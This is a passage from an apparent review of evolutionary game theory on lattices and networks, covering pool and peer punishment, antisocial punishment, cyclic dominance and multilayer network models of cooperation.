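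Hubs disrupt the mechanism that works on the lattice. After the defectors have gone, a punishing hub earns as much as a non-punishing cooperator with the same number of links, but both earn far more than their neighbours, who copy them. The strategies of a few hubs then determine the outcome, and the punishers' small advantage at the borders with defectors has little effect.

*Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (2021) describes a different model in which network structure can also hinder the evolution of punishment. Without a network, punishers in this model can evolve if they also fine cooperators who do not punish and give these second-order fines the right weight relative to the fines on defectors.

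## Institutional punishment and cyclic dominance

Pool punishers contribute γ to the sanctioning fund even where nobody defects, so they earn less there than ordinary cooperators, whereas peer punishers earn the same. Pool punishers can survive only if something stops ordinary cooperators from displacing them.

*Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc, 2011) uses the same square lattice, groups of five and noise (K = 0.5) as the earlier work on peer punishment. A group contains N_C ordinary cooperators and N_O pool punishers, including the player.

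| Strategy | Payoff from one group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cooperator | r(N_C + N_O)/5 − 1 |
| Pool punisher | r(N_C + N_O)/5 − 1 − γ |
| Defector, at least one pool punisher in the group | r(N_C + N_O)/5 − β |
| Defector, no pool punisher in the group | rN_C/5 |

A single payment of γ can finance a fine of β on each of four defectors, and the model has no constraint ensuring that the fund can cover these fines.

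### Three strategies that beat one another

The following payoffs apply to players on a straight border between two strategies, with r = 2, γ = 0.1 and β = 0.79.

| Border | Payoffs | Who tends to advance |
|---|---|---|
| Pool punishers and defectors | 1.70 and −0.36 | Pool punishers |
| Defectors and ordinary cooperators | 2.80 and 2.20 | Defectors |
| Ordinary cooperators and pool punishers | 5.00 and 4.50 | Ordinary cooperators |

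Under institutional punishment, punishers spread into areas of defectors, ordinary cooperators spread into areas of punishers, and defectors spread into areas of ordinary cooperators. This cyclic dominance, which resembles rock-paper-scissors, can allow all three strategies to coexist on a large lattice. Peer punishment does not produce this cycle, because ordinary cooperators have no advantage over peer punishers when no defectors are nearby.

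### How the outcome changes with the fine

At r = 2, ordinary cooperators cannot survive beside defectors without help. Szolnoki and colleagues varied the fine for many values of the cost.

| Cost γ | Outcomes at r = 2 as the fine rises |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Defectors only, then defectors with punishers, then punishers only, then all three in a cycle |
| 0.1 | Defectors only, then defectors with punishers, then all three in a cycle |
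| Above 0.212 | Defectors only, then punishers only, then all three in a cycle |

At a punishment cost of γ = 0.01, the population changes gradually as the fine rises. Once the fine is high enough, punishers survive among defectors in compact clusters, and at higher fines they eliminate the defectors. The range of fines in which the two coexist narrows steadily as the cost rises and vanishes at γ = 0.212. Above that cost, the population jumps from all defectors to all punishers as the fine rises.

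The straight border between punishers and defectors helps explain how much the fine must rise to offset a higher cost. A punisher at the border pays into the fund in all five of its groups, while the defector opposite is fined in four, so raising the fine by 1 offsets a rise of 0.8 in the cost. As noise decreases in the simulations, the boundary between the parameter regions where only defectors or only punishers survive approaches a line with this slope.

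Once the cycle exists, raising the fine reduces the share of punishers. A higher fine weakens defectors, the only players who replace ordinary cooperators, and ordinary cooperators replace punishers.

In a simple well-mixed version of rock-paper-scissors, strengthening one strategy benefits the strategy that beats it. Suppose punishers replace defectors at rate a, defectors replace ordinary cooperators at rate b, and ordinary cooperators replace punishers at rate c. Gains and losses balance when the shares of punishers, ordinary cooperators and defectors are in the ratio b : a : c. If all three rates are equal, each strategy has a third of the population. If a higher fine then doubles a, the balance shifts to half ordinary cooperators and a quarter each of punishers and defectors.

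For the same reason, a higher cost can increase the share of punishers. It makes punishment less effective, so more defectors survive to limit the spread of ordinary cooperators.

At r = 3.5, ordinary cooperators still die out beside defectors without punishers. At a cost of 0.01, the population goes from defectors only to defectors with punishers and then to the cycle, without a stage of punishers only. At a cost of 0.4 and fines between about 0.61 and 0.66, the cycle is unusual because one of its three competitors is a mixture of defectors and punishers. This mixture beats pure defectors but loses to ordinary cooperators.

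At the same cost, the ordinary cycle appears only at fines above 1.30. Just above this value, most of the lattice consists of defectors, with growing islands of punishers and shrinking islands of ordinary cooperators. An island of ordinary cooperators survives only if it reaches an island of punishers, which it then takes over. In a range of fines just below 1.30, either the ordinary cooperators or the punishers die out by chance. If the ordinary cooperators die out first, punishers take over the lattice, and if the punishers die out first, defectors do.

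At r = 3.8, ordinary cooperators can coexist with defectors without punishers. At a moderate fine, punishers abruptly replace the ordinary cooperators through the same indirect competition for territory as with peer punishment. At a cost of 0.1, however, raising the fine further first brings ordinary cooperators back and then eliminates the punishers, restoring the original mixture. Defectors are rarest at the highest fine that still leaves only defectors and punishers on the lattice. With peer punishment, by contrast, a high enough fine on this lattice always removed defectors.

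Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, calculated when the cycle appears under weak selection. Their network has no triangles, every player has k neighbours, and players compare themselves with one neighbour at a time. The condition is

2β > (k + 1)(1 + γ) − r.

The right side is the net cost to a rare punisher, who contributes 1 and pays γ in each of k + 1 groups and gets back r in total from its own contributions. The left side is the fine on a defecting neighbour, who shares two groups with the punisher. In a well-mixed population, a rare punisher competes mostly with defectors from other groups, so no fine is high enough for punishers to displace defectors.

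With k = 4, r = 2 and γ = 0.1, the fine must exceed 1.75. In the lattice simulations, the cycle already exists at a fine of 0.79. Payoffs affect copying much more strongly in those simulations, so compact clusters give punishers additional protection.

### The same cycle with abstainers

Cycles of this kind were already known from games in which players may abstain. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) counts these games among the first outside the standard rock-paper-scissors model in which cyclic dominance arose spontaneously. In *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games* (2002), Szabó and Hauert studied cooperators, defectors and abstainers on a square lattice. Abstainers received a fixed income of 1, and each player's payoff came from one group of five.

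Below r = 2, only abstainers survived, since even in a group of five cooperators each member earns less than 1. Between 2 and 4.60, all three strategies coexisted in travelling waves. Above 4.60, abstainers died out. When everyone had to play, cooperators survived only if r was above 4.53, so abstainers allowed cooperation to persist over an additional range covering more than half of the possible values of r. Like pool punishers in the other model, abstainers take territory from defectors and lose it to cooperators.

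Just above r = 2, defectors are very rare, and if they die out by chance, cooperators fill the whole lattice. Szabó and Hauert therefore used very large lattices near this value and prepared the starting arrangement, for example by placing neighbouring strips of defectors and abstainers among cooperators.

### When the lattice is too small

The same difficulty affects pool punishment. Szolnoki and colleagues ran the game with r = 2, γ = 0.1 and β = 0.79 on a 390 × 390 lattice. From a random start, only punishers remained after 1,000 steps. When the lattice started with large blocks of all three strategies bordering one another, the three-strategy cycle developed and persisted.

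To test which final state was more stable, the researchers put the two side by side. After 1,600 steps, the cycle had taken over the punishers' half. From a random start, the cycle appears reliably only on lattices more than 1,500 players wide (over two million players).

A random start gives misleading results on a small lattice because the strategies disappear at different speeds. Defectors quickly eliminate scattered ordinary cooperators, and punishers then eliminate the defectors. Ordinary cooperators would do well among the punishers, but they cannot return because players only copy one another. On a much larger lattice, all three strategies survive by chance in a few areas for long enough that the cycle can form and spread.

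The remedy is to let regions prepared in different states compete, as in the test of abstainers against tolerant players. Any state that is stable with some of the strategies is also a possible final state of the full game, so three strategies give up to seven combinations to consider. A single run can test all of these states if they are arranged in large blocks so that every pair shares a border, and each block settles before the blocks compete.

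At r = 3.5, random starts on lattices more than 5,000 players wide usually ended in a mixture of defectors and punishers. A 10 by 10 block of ordinary cooperators was enough to upset this state, and after a long transition the population settled into the cycle that includes this mixture.

Perc and colleagues add that random starts are perhaps the most unnatural way to study human cooperation, because movements usually begin locally among like-minded people. The phase diagrams also describe very large lattices. A small population whose members only copy one another might well end up with only punishers, as on the lattice of 152,000, and stay that way until someone tries not paying.

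### Peer punishers against pool punishers

*Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó, 2011) places peer punishers and pool punishers on a lattice with ordinary cooperators and defectors. In the hard version of peer punishment, a punisher pays γ for each defector and fines each one β. In the weak version, both amounts are a quarter as large. Pool punishment works as before.

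| Type of punisher | Paid by a border punisher | Fines on the defector opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | 5γ | 4β |
| Peer, hard | 7γ | 7β |
| Peer, weak | 1.75γ | 1.75β |

Hard peer punishers do better than pool punishers on this border whenever β is more than two-thirds of γ. They also beat pool punishers in direct contact when there are no defectors, since they then lose no payoff by punishing. In the simulations with hard peer punishment, pool punishers died out.

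At r = 2 and a cost of 0.8, peer punishers could advance against defectors once the fine was above about 1.0, but defectors still usually won at fines up to 1.48. Punishing lowers the payoff of a punisher on a straight border by 5.6 at this cost. Ordinary cooperators avoid this loss, so they spread along the border in a layer one player thick. Defectors can break through this layer and take the punishers' territory. Between fines of 1.48 and 2.10, the advances in both directions balanced and all three strategies coexisted. Above 2.10, punishers won. On a finite lattice at the lower fines, punishers could also win if a large enough group of them outlived the ordinary cooperators.

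With weak peer punishment, pool punishers do better on a straight border with defectors if β is more than about 1.44 times γ. At r = 3.8, they survived only when the cost was below about 0.025. At a cost of 0.005, a rising fine produced six outcomes:

1. defectors with ordinary cooperators
2. defectors with peer punishers
3. defectors with pool punishers
4. defectors with both types of punisher
5. defectors with peer punishers
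6. peer punishers only

Pool punishers win at intermediate fines because enough defectors remain to separate the clusters of cooperative types. As the fine rises further, the strips of defectors between the clusters narrow and the clusters merge more often. Peer punishers then meet pool punishers directly and replace them, because peer punishers avoid the permanent cost of the fund.

At r = 2, defectors, peer punishers and pool punishers can form a cycle in which defectors beat peer punishers, peer punishers beat pool punishers, and pool punishers beat defectors. With β = 0.7 and γ = 0.025, this cycle took over an area occupied by the cycle of defectors, ordinary cooperators and pool punishers.

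Competition between pool and peer punishers can also eliminate both. At a punishment cost of 0.1 and fines just below 0.98, only defectors survived. A large block of pool punishers could have defeated them, but a single peer punisher or ordinary cooperator inside such a block multiplies and replaces the pool punishers. Its descendants then lose the territory to defectors. Without peer punishers in the game, fines of this size sustain the cycle.

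### Fining those who do not pay into the fund

Pool punishers need more help in a well-mixed population. In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010) calculated how often each strategy would dominate if players always copied higher earners and rarely switched at random. When everyone had to play, defectors took over. The table shows the results when players could abstain, using a population of 100 for the contest between the two types of punisher.

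| | No fines on second-order free riders | Fines on second-order free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Pool punishers, without peer punishers in the game | 14% of the time | 100% |
| Pool punishers, competing with peer punishers | 0.3% | 100% |
| Peer punishers, competing with pool punishers | 95% | 0% |

Second-order fines determine whether pool punishment is stable, because a cooperator who has not contributed to the punishment fund can be identified even when nobody defects. Sigmund and colleagues note that this stability lowers payoffs. In their example with r = 3 and a contribution of 0.7 to the fund, everyone earns 1.3 under pool punishment, compared with 2 under peer punishment when nobody defects.

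In the 2011 lattice model, punishers can return without the help of abstainers or second-order fines. Defectors pay a fine only in groups that contain a punisher, so ordinary cooperators lose their protection when they spread away from punishers. Defectors can then remove these cooperators, and punishers can return.

*Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) removed this local link by making every defector on the lattice pay the fine β, whether or not there is a punisher nearby, and every ordinary cooperator pay a fraction δ of it. Punishers and ordinary cooperators then differ only in what they pay, which is γ for punishers and δβ for ordinary cooperators, wherever they are. Punishers replace ordinary cooperators if δβ is greater than γ and disappear if it is smaller. With r = 4, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, ordinary cooperators won at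 a fine of 1.99 and punishers at 2.01.

Without second-order fines, δ is zero and punishers in this model always lose. The lattice therefore does not help solve the second-order problem, although Perc presents the result as an effect of spatial structure. The lattice does help punishers against defectors, and punishers can survive at r below 3.74, the minimum ordinary cooperators need to survive without punishment.

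Perc also checked whether the fund could pay for itself. Payments cover the fines if

γ × (share of punishers) ≥ β × (share of defectors + δ × share of ordinary cooperators).

With γ = 1, β = 2 and no ordinary cooperators, the fund balances as long as defectors make up no more than a third of the population. When fines are only slightly above the cost, it can balance even if almost half the population defects. The fund never balanced where ordinary cooperators survived, but this follows largely from the assumption that fines are the same everywhere. Under that assumption, one of the two cooperative types always has the advantage, so ordinary cooperators survive only where nobody pays into the fund.

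A tax on everyone can also finance punishment, so that second-order free riders pay part of the cost. In *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2023) combined a uniform tax with extra payments by punishers and again found that strategies could coexist through cyclic dominance.

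## Defectors who punish

Contributing and punishing are separate choices, so a defector can also punish. In some models, defectors fine other defectors for free-riding, even though they free-ride too. In others, they fine cooperators, which is called antisocial punishment. The two kinds of punishment have very different effects on cooperation.

### Defectors who fine other defectors

In *Punish, but not too hard*, Helbing and colleagues placed ordinary cooperators, ordinary defectors and punishing defectors on the square lattice at r = 3.8, with no punishing cooperators. A punishing defector fines every other defector in its group β/4, including other punishing defectors, and pays γ/4 for each fine.

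A punishing defector never earns more than an ordinary defector would in the same position, but it can still displace ordinary defectors because it fines its neighbours and not itself. Suppose two neighbouring defectors are surrounded by cooperators, with β = 0.6 and γ = 0.05. The cooperator on the far side of each defector earns 11.72. The table shows what each defector earns and how likely it is to copy that cooperator when it compares their payoffs at K = 0.5.

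| Defector | Payoff | Chance of copying the cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, next to an ordinary defector | 13.68 | 1.9% |
| Punishing, next to an ordinary defector | 13.66 | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, next to a punishing defector | 13.38 | 3.5% |
| Punishing, next to a punishing defector | 13.36 | 3.7% |

A defector, whether ordinary or punishing, is almost twice as likely to return to cooperation if it has a punishing neighbour. When an ordinary defector is paired with a punishing one, the ordinary defector usually returns to cooperation first.

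This advantage depends on having cooperators nearby. A punishing defector surrounded by ordinary defectors loses 0.25 by imposing twenty fines, and each of its neighbours loses only 0.30. Helbing and colleagues found that punishing defectors would disappear without cooperators nearby.

Cooperators and punishing defectors can form an alliance. Cooperators provide the payoffs that punishing defectors depend on, and punishing defectors keep ordinary defectors away from the cooperators. In a run with the fine and cost used above, ordinary defectors spread first, because they exploit cooperators without the cost of punishing. Eventually some area happened to contain a suitable mixture of cooperators and punishing defectors, which then expanded in a nearly constant ratio until the ordinary defectors were gone. The ratio is self-correcting because cooperators that advance alone have too few punishers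 around them and are exploited by ordinary defectors, while punishing defectors that advance alone run out of cooperators to exploit.

Punishing defectors affect the outcome only if the cost of punishing is below 0.095. Below that cost, the population goes through four states as the fine rises:

1. cooperators with ordinary defectors
2. cooperators with punishing defectors
3. cooperators with both types of defector
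4. cooperators with ordinary defectors again

Cooperation jumps when punishing defectors replace ordinary defectors, because only about half as many of them survive. At a punishment cost of 0.01, ordinary defectors return once the fine exceeds 2.17, and cooperation declines. Above 3.88, punishing defectors have disappeared and the population is the same as it would be without punishment. Cooperation is therefore highest at an intermediate fine.

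High fines fail because punishing defectors also fine each other. With a fine of 3 and a cost of 0.01, each member of an isolated pair of punishing defectors loses about 1.5, and its chance of copying the cooperator on its other side rises to 29 percent. Punishing defectors become so scarce that ordinary defectors can settle in places with no punishing defectors nearby. Punishing cooperators never fine one another, so higher fines do not weaken them in the same way.

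The cost limit falls from 0.095 as r rises, and at r of about 4.7 defectors who punish no longer survive, whatever the cost of punishing. When r is high, cooperators do well enough on their own to keep all defectors rare, which leaves too few punishing defectors for the alliance.

### Two kinds of punisher living together

When punishing cooperators are also present, punishing defectors usually die out early. Helbing and colleagues found an exception in a small range of parameters, for example at r = 3.5, β = 0.12 and γ = 0.005.

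By step 250 of this run, ordinary defectors prevailed. Defectors had eliminated the ordinary cooperators, who cannot survive beside them at this r. Punishing cooperators and punishing defectors then expanded together. By step 12,000 the ordinary defectors had disappeared, leaving patches of both types of punisher on the lattice. The punishing defectors free-rode on the punishing cooperators' contributions and helped them fine ordinary defectors.

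In this example, a punishing defector gives up 0.0025 to fine a neighboring ordinary defector 0.06, which is 24 times the cost. This advantage is very small on a lattice where players often copy by mistake, so the process takes thousands of steps. A higher fine hurts punishing defectors because both types of punisher fine them, and a higher cost removes their advantage over ordinary defectors. Either change eliminates them and ends the coexistence.

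A related division of labour can occur in a well-mixed population. Helbing and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Eldakar and Wilson that defectors who punish can survive there alongside cooperators who do not, as long as ordinary defectors are scarce enough.

### The objection from antisocial punishment

The lattice models of punishment described so far let punishers fine only defectors. Experiments with people had already shown that some defectors pay to fine cooperators, which is called antisocial punishment. Nakamaru, Rand and colleagues (2010), in *Anti-social punishment can prevent the co-evolution of punishment and cooperation*, added this behaviour to a spatial model. They found that evolution can favour antisocial punishment, and that when it does, punishment no longer promotes cooperation. They saw no justification for assuming that cooperators are never punished, and argued that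 the earlier results depended on that assumption.

In *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, Hauser, Nowak and Rand give a simple version of this argument for well-mixed populations in which players often switch strategy at random. Each player either cooperates or defects, and can fine cooperators, defectors, both or neither, which gives eight strategies. Random switching keeps these about equally common, so about half the players fine cooperators and about half fine defectors. Cooperators and defectors then lose the same amount on average, and the condition for cooperation is the same as it would be without punishment.

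This weakens an earlier argument that frequent random switching promotes cooperation by steadily producing players who punish defectors, since such switching produces antisocial punishers equally often. For models in which players can abstain from the game, Hauser and colleagues report that, when random switches are rare, abstaining no longer rescues cooperation once antisocial punishment is possible, unless abstainers cannot punish cooperators.

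García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, allowed all possible strategies. In their model, coordinated punishment could emerge from individual interactions, but coordinated antisocial punishment could undermine cooperation.

### Punishers on both sides

Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, tested the objection on large square lattices with groups of five and noise K = 0.5. In their model, punishing cooperators and antisocial punishers impose the same fine and bear the same cost, so neither has a built-in advantage. Suppose a group contains N_C ordinary cooperators, N_P punishing cooperators, N_D ordinary defectors and N_A antisocial punishers, including the player. Each player receives r(N_C + N_P)/5 from the pot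 and pays the following amounts.

| Strategy | Contribution | Loss from fines | Cost of punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cooperator | 1 | βN_A/4 | 0 |
| Punishing cooperator | 1 | βN_A/4 | γ(N_D + N_A)/4 |
| Ordinary defector | 0 | βN_P/4 | 0 |
| Antisocial punisher | 0 | βN_P/4 | γ(N_C + N_P)/4 |

Unlike the punishing defectors of the 2010 models, antisocial punishers do not fine each other or ordinary defectors. When no cooperators are nearby, they have no one to punish, so they earn the same as ordinary defectors.

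At r = 3.8, where clusters of cooperators can survive without punishment, antisocial punishers hardly affect the outcome. With a punishment cost of 0.4, ordinary cooperators and defectors coexist at low fines. At a fine of 0.229, punishing cooperators abruptly replace the ordinary cooperators, through the same separation into territories as in the models without antisocial punishment. At a fine of 0.361, the last defectors disappear. Antisocial punishers survive only in a tiny range of parameters. With a punishment cost of 0.02, for example, they abruptly replace ordinary defectors at a fine of 0.284 and coexist with punishing cooperators, whose share falls slightly. A somewhat higher fine eliminates the antisocial punishers.

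### A protective layer of ordinary defectors

At r = 3.0, cooperators cannot survive without punishment. In simulations with only punishing cooperators and antisocial punishers, cooperation also died out at every fine and cost. The table lists the payoffs at a straight border for β = 0.8 and γ = 0.36, which show why punishing does not help here.

| Border | Payoffs | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cooperators and ordinary defectors | 5.80 and 4.20 | 1.60 |
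| Punishing cooperators and antisocial punishers | 3.77 and 2.17 | 1.60 |
| Punishing cooperators and ordinary defectors | 5.17 and 2.80 | 2.37 |

When both sides punish, each border player pays to impose seven fines and receives seven, so both sides lose the same amount and the difference in payoff is the same as without punishment. At r = 3.0, that difference is too small for cooperators to keep their territory once the border becomes ragged. Punishing cooperators have a larger advantage against ordinary defectors, who do not impose fines.

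With all four strategies present, however, punishing cooperators took over the whole lattice for a sizeable range of fines and costs. Szolnoki and Perc followed one such run, using the values in the table, on a lattice 800 players wide. The run began with equal shares of the four strategies, mixed at random.

Both types of cooperator declined quickly at first because they had not yet formed compact clusters. Soon almost all the players left on the lattice were ordinary defectors and antisocial punishers. One small cluster of punishing cooperators survived inside an area of ordinary defectors and began to grow, because punishing cooperators beat ordinary defectors at these values.

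When such a cluster reaches an area of antisocial punishers, both types of defector stand next to punishing cooperators. On a straight front, both receive the same share of the pots and the same fines, but an antisocial punisher also pays 7γ/4, or 0.63, to fine the cooperators. It earns 2.17, while an ordinary defector beside it earns 2.80. When the two compare payoffs, the antisocial punisher copies the ordinary defector 78 percent of the time, and the reverse happens 22 percent of the time. Ordinary defectors spread along the front until they surround the cluster.

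The layer then moves outwards. If it is one player thick, an antisocial punisher just outside it shares a group with only one cooperator and earns 0.31, while the neighbouring ordinary defector in the layer earns 2.80. The punisher copies that defector almost every time it compares their payoffs. On the inner side, punishing cooperators keep replacing ordinary defectors. If the layer becomes thick, its outer side stops advancing because the defectors there have no contact with cooperators and all earn nothing. The cooperators then catch up and make the layer thin again.

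The antisocial punishers eventually disappear, and the ordinary defectors left in the layer can then displace only each other. Punishing cooperators replace these defectors too, and in this run the punishing cooperators occupied the whole lattice after 6,000 steps.

Antisocial punishers thus have second-order free riders of their own, the ordinary defectors who leave the fining of cooperators to them.

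Szolnoki and Perc tested the layer's effect directly by placing two blocks of punishing cooperators among antisocial punishers on a lattice 200 players wide, at β = 0.8 and γ = 0.3. The larger block had no layer and shrank. The smaller block started with a thin layer of ordinary defectors around it and grew until punishing cooperators took over the lattice within 2,000 steps. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the block with the layer grew despite starting smaller.

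### When the layer fails

The protection depends on the cost of punishing. If the cost is too high relative to the fine, punishing cooperators cannot expand even among ordinary defectors. All cooperators die out, and the two types of defector, which now earn the same, slowly displace each other at random. Ordinary defectors are usually more likely to win because they tend to be more numerous by then.

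If the cost of punishing is too low, antisocial punishers gain little by giving it up. At γ = 0.065, the payoff difference between the two types of defector on a straight front is only 0.11, so an antisocial punisher copies an ordinary defector in 56 percent of comparisons instead of 78. The layer of ordinary defectors then forms too slowly to keep antisocial punishers away from the cooperators. At this cost and a fine of 0.52, the strategies dominate each other cyclically: antisocial punishers beat punishing cooperators, punishing cooperators beat ordinary defectors, and ordinary defectors beat antisocial punishers near cooperators. At still lower costs, antisocial punishers can eliminate all the other strategies.

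Raising the cost from a low level therefore helps punishing cooperators, although they bear it too. Szolnoki and Perc found that, at a fine of 0.8, a higher cost made punishing cooperators advance more slowly against ordinary defectors but made ordinary defectors advance faster against antisocial punishers. As in the cycle with pool punishers, strengthening one strategy mainly benefits the strategy that beats it.

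The layer also requires that nobody fines ordinary defectors for failing to punish cooperators. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* describes a model with two punishment funds, in which antisocial punishers also spend part of their fund on fining defectors who do not contribute to it. With these fines, antisocial punishers dominated when the common pot returned little on contributions and the punishment funds returned a lot, both in a well-mixed population and on a lattice of 40,000 players with eight neighbours each. The lattice still favoured cooperation, since cooperators who punish displaced antisocial punishers at a much lower r than in the well-mixed population.

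### Population size or starting mix

Szolnoki and Perc attribute the contrary result of Nakamaru and colleagues to lattices that were too small, and describe that result as highly sensitive to the starting shares of the strategies. The update rule probably does not explain the disagreement, because Szolnoki and Perc reached the same final state when they repeated their simulations with a rule in which payoffs affect survival, as in the earlier study. With that rule, the borders were more ragged and the process took longer.

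The two studies started from different situations. According to Hauser and colleagues, the 2010 study asked whether cooperative mutants could invade a population of defectors. If those defectors are antisocial punishers, a larger lattice alone does not help, because even a large block of punishing cooperators shrinks without a layer of ordinary defectors around it. Occasional random switching could eventually create an area of ordinary defectors, since the two types of defector earn the same when no cooperators are nearby, but this may take a long time.

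When all four strategies start in equal shares, the outcome depends heavily on population size. In the run described above, a single cluster of punishing cooperators survived among 640,000 players. If that rate is typical, a lattice of 100 by 100 players would contain such a cluster in only about one run in 64, and the other runs would end with defectors. Even when the starting mix makes it possible for punishing cooperators to win, their chance of winning therefore depends on the size of the population.

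The games also differed, with players meeting in pairs in the 2010 study and in groups of five in Szolnoki and Perc's. Szolnoki and Perc's explanation is convincing for very large populations that start with a mixture of all four strategies. In a community of a few hundred people, the pessimistic result of Nakamaru and colleagues is more likely at low r, unless the punishing cooperators already form a cluster bordered by ordinary defectors.

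## Cooperation on multilayer networks

The models described so far use a single network. *Evolutionary games on multilayer networks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) reviews models that join several networks, called layers. Modellers have mostly joined the layers in the following ways.

| Link between layers | Who is in the layers | What copying depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Linked payoffs | Different players, each with a counterpart in the other layer | Payoffs in both layers |
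| Shared players | The same people, free to act differently in each layer | Each person's total payoff over all layers |
| Separate playing and copying | The same people, with one strategy each | Payoffs from one layer, compared with neighbours in the other |

### Clusters that need a counterpart

Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2013), in *Interdependent network reciprocity in evolutionary games*, placed the public goods game on two square lattices. Groups had five members and the noise K was 0.5. Every player had a counterpart in the same position on the other lattice. Players copied only neighbours on their own lattice, but instead of comparing payoffs they compared a utility:

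U = (1 − p − q) × own payoff + p × average payoff of the player's four neighbours + q × average payoff of the counterpart's four neighbours.

The weight p (α in the paper) applies to a player's own lattice, and q (β in the paper) sets how strongly the two lattices depend on each other. When both are zero, this is the ordinary game, in which cooperators survive above r = 3.74. When both are 0.45, cooperators survive from r = 1.65 and take over completely at about 1.75.

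The utility helps cooperators because it gives less weight to a player's own payoff, which favours defectors, and more to the payoffs of whole neighbourhoods, which favour clusters of cooperators. At r = 3.3, a lone defector among cooperators earns 3.0 more than each of its neighbours. With p = 0.15 and q = 0.5, and cooperators everywhere on the other lattice, its utility is only 0.9 higher than theirs.

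The same weights make clusters depend on the players opposite them in the other layer. The table shows a straight border between cooperators and defectors at r = 3.3.

| Situation | Border cooperator's lead over the defector opposite | Chance of copying that defector when comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game on one lattice | 2.26 | 1.1% |
| Coupled, same border on the other lattice | 2.81 | 0.4% |
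| Coupled, only defectors nearby on the other lattice | 1.26 | 7.5% |

A cluster of cooperators gains from the coupling if the other layer has a matching cluster. Otherwise it does worse than on a single lattice, because half of its players' utility comes from a part of the other layer where everyone earns nothing.

Wang and colleagues showed this with a prepared initial state, using the same values of r, p and q on lattices 200 players wide. They placed one circular cluster of cooperators in the same position on both lattices and two others on one lattice only, then scattered more cooperators at random. The scattered cooperators and the unmatched clusters soon died out. The matched cluster survived the early losses and spread across both lattices by step 10,000. Wang and colleagues call this interdependent network reciprocity.

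In another test, at r = 3.5, continually shuffling the strategies on one lattice prevented clusters from forming there. Cooperators then died out on the undisturbed lattice too, although they spread widely there without the shuffling. The prepared start is stronger evidence that matching places matter, because shuffling removes all clusters from the shuffled lattice, not just the matching ones.

The low thresholds are only partly due to the second lattice. Wang and colleagues point out that raising p and q together does not show which of them causes the improvement. When they varied the two separately, raising q did little if p was small. With three coupled lattices at r = 3.5, the mechanism worked well only once p exceeded about 0.17. Players therefore have to give some weight to their own neighbours' payoffs, which they can also do on a single lattice.

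### How much coupling helps

Too much coupling between networks can reduce cooperation. *Optimal interdependence between networks for the evolution of cooperation* (2013) studied the prisoner's dilemma on two square lattices, where only some players, chosen at random, received extra payoff from their counterparts on the other lattice. Cooperation was highest when about half the players had such a link, whatever the temptation to defect, T. The links also had to be strong, although at low and moderate T cooperation fell slightly when their strength exceeded 0.7.

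Players with a link to another layer have higher payoffs, so their neighbours tend to copy them, as they would copy hubs on a scale-free network, and this helps cooperators for the same reason. If every player has such a link, no player has this advantage over the others. In a test of this explanation, making linked players' strategies twenty times harder to copy removed the benefit of the links, and making unlinked players' strategies harder to copy strengthened it.

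Links that carried payoffs in only one direction barely helped. At high T, cooperators also died out if too few players had links, however strong the links were. They needed a share of linked players of at least about 19 percent, which the authors relate to the density at which linked players' influence can reach across the lattice. An intermediate share also worked best under unconditional imitation, on a triangular lattice, and in the snowdrift game.

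*Probabilistic interconnection between interdependent networks promotes cooperation in the public goods game* (2012) found that cooperation peaked at an intermediate probability of links between two lattices. Similarly, *Self-organization towards optimally interdependent networks by means of coevolution* (2014) found that cooperation was highest when about half of the players had an outside link. Players in that model earned the right to a link by successfully passing on their strategy.

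Coupling can also do harm when the layers hold different games. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of cooperation and competition in multilayer networks*, coupled a public goods game to a contest in which players compete for a share of a fixed resource with either low or high effort. High effort wins a larger share but adds nothing to the total. The same players took part in both games, on two identical square lattices, and chose a strategy separately for each. Cooperation in the public goods game enlarged the resource in the contest, and high effort in the contest lowered the synergy factor r in the public goods game.

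At a feedback strength of 0.4 and a basic r of 3.7, a group has an effective r of 5.18 if all its members make a low effort in the contest and 2.22 if they all make a high effort. With a large resource at stake, weak feedback led to full defection in the public goods game. Moderate feedback in both directions produced full cooperation in both games, but stronger feedback brought defectors back. Cooperation made the resource larger and more worth competing for, and this competition then undermined cooperation.

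Cooperation also depended on location here. In one run with a basic r of 3.55, the average effective r settled at about 4.5, but clusters of cooperators stopped growing because they ran into areas where high effort kept the effective r low.

### The same people in several networks

In 2012 Jesús Gómez-Gardeñes and his co-authors modelled the same players in a prisoner's dilemma on several random networks. Players could cooperate in one network and defect in another, and others copied them according to their total payoff across the networks. Cooperation survived even when the temptation to defect was extremely high, as Liang, Wang and colleagues (2021) summarise in *Dynamical reciprocity in interacting games*.

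When players compare their total payoffs across layers, a strategy that earns less in one layer can still spread there if its users earn enough in others. Suppose a cooperator earns 2 in some layer and a neighbouring defector earns 3. On a single network, the cooperator would tend to copy the defector. But if the cooperator earns 12 in its other layers and the defector earns 8, their totals are 14 and 11, and the defector tends to copy the cooperator instead.

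Multiple layers can also help defectors. *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026) reports that with several layers, defectors survive over a wide range of the harmony game, in which cooperating always gives the higher payoff and everybody cooperates on a single network. Many layers therefore blur the difference between strategies, which helps whichever strategy would otherwise lose.

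Hubs strengthen this effect. The same review describes work by Kaj-Kolja Kleineberg and Dirk Helbing on scale-free layers, where the outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma and the harmony game became more similar as the number of layers grew and the same players became hubs in all of them. They call this topological enslavement. A player who is a hub in every layer has such a high total payoff that others copy its behaviour in every layer, even where that behaviour brings a low payoff. According to *Multilayer Network Science* (2024), the starting arrangement then determines the outcome.

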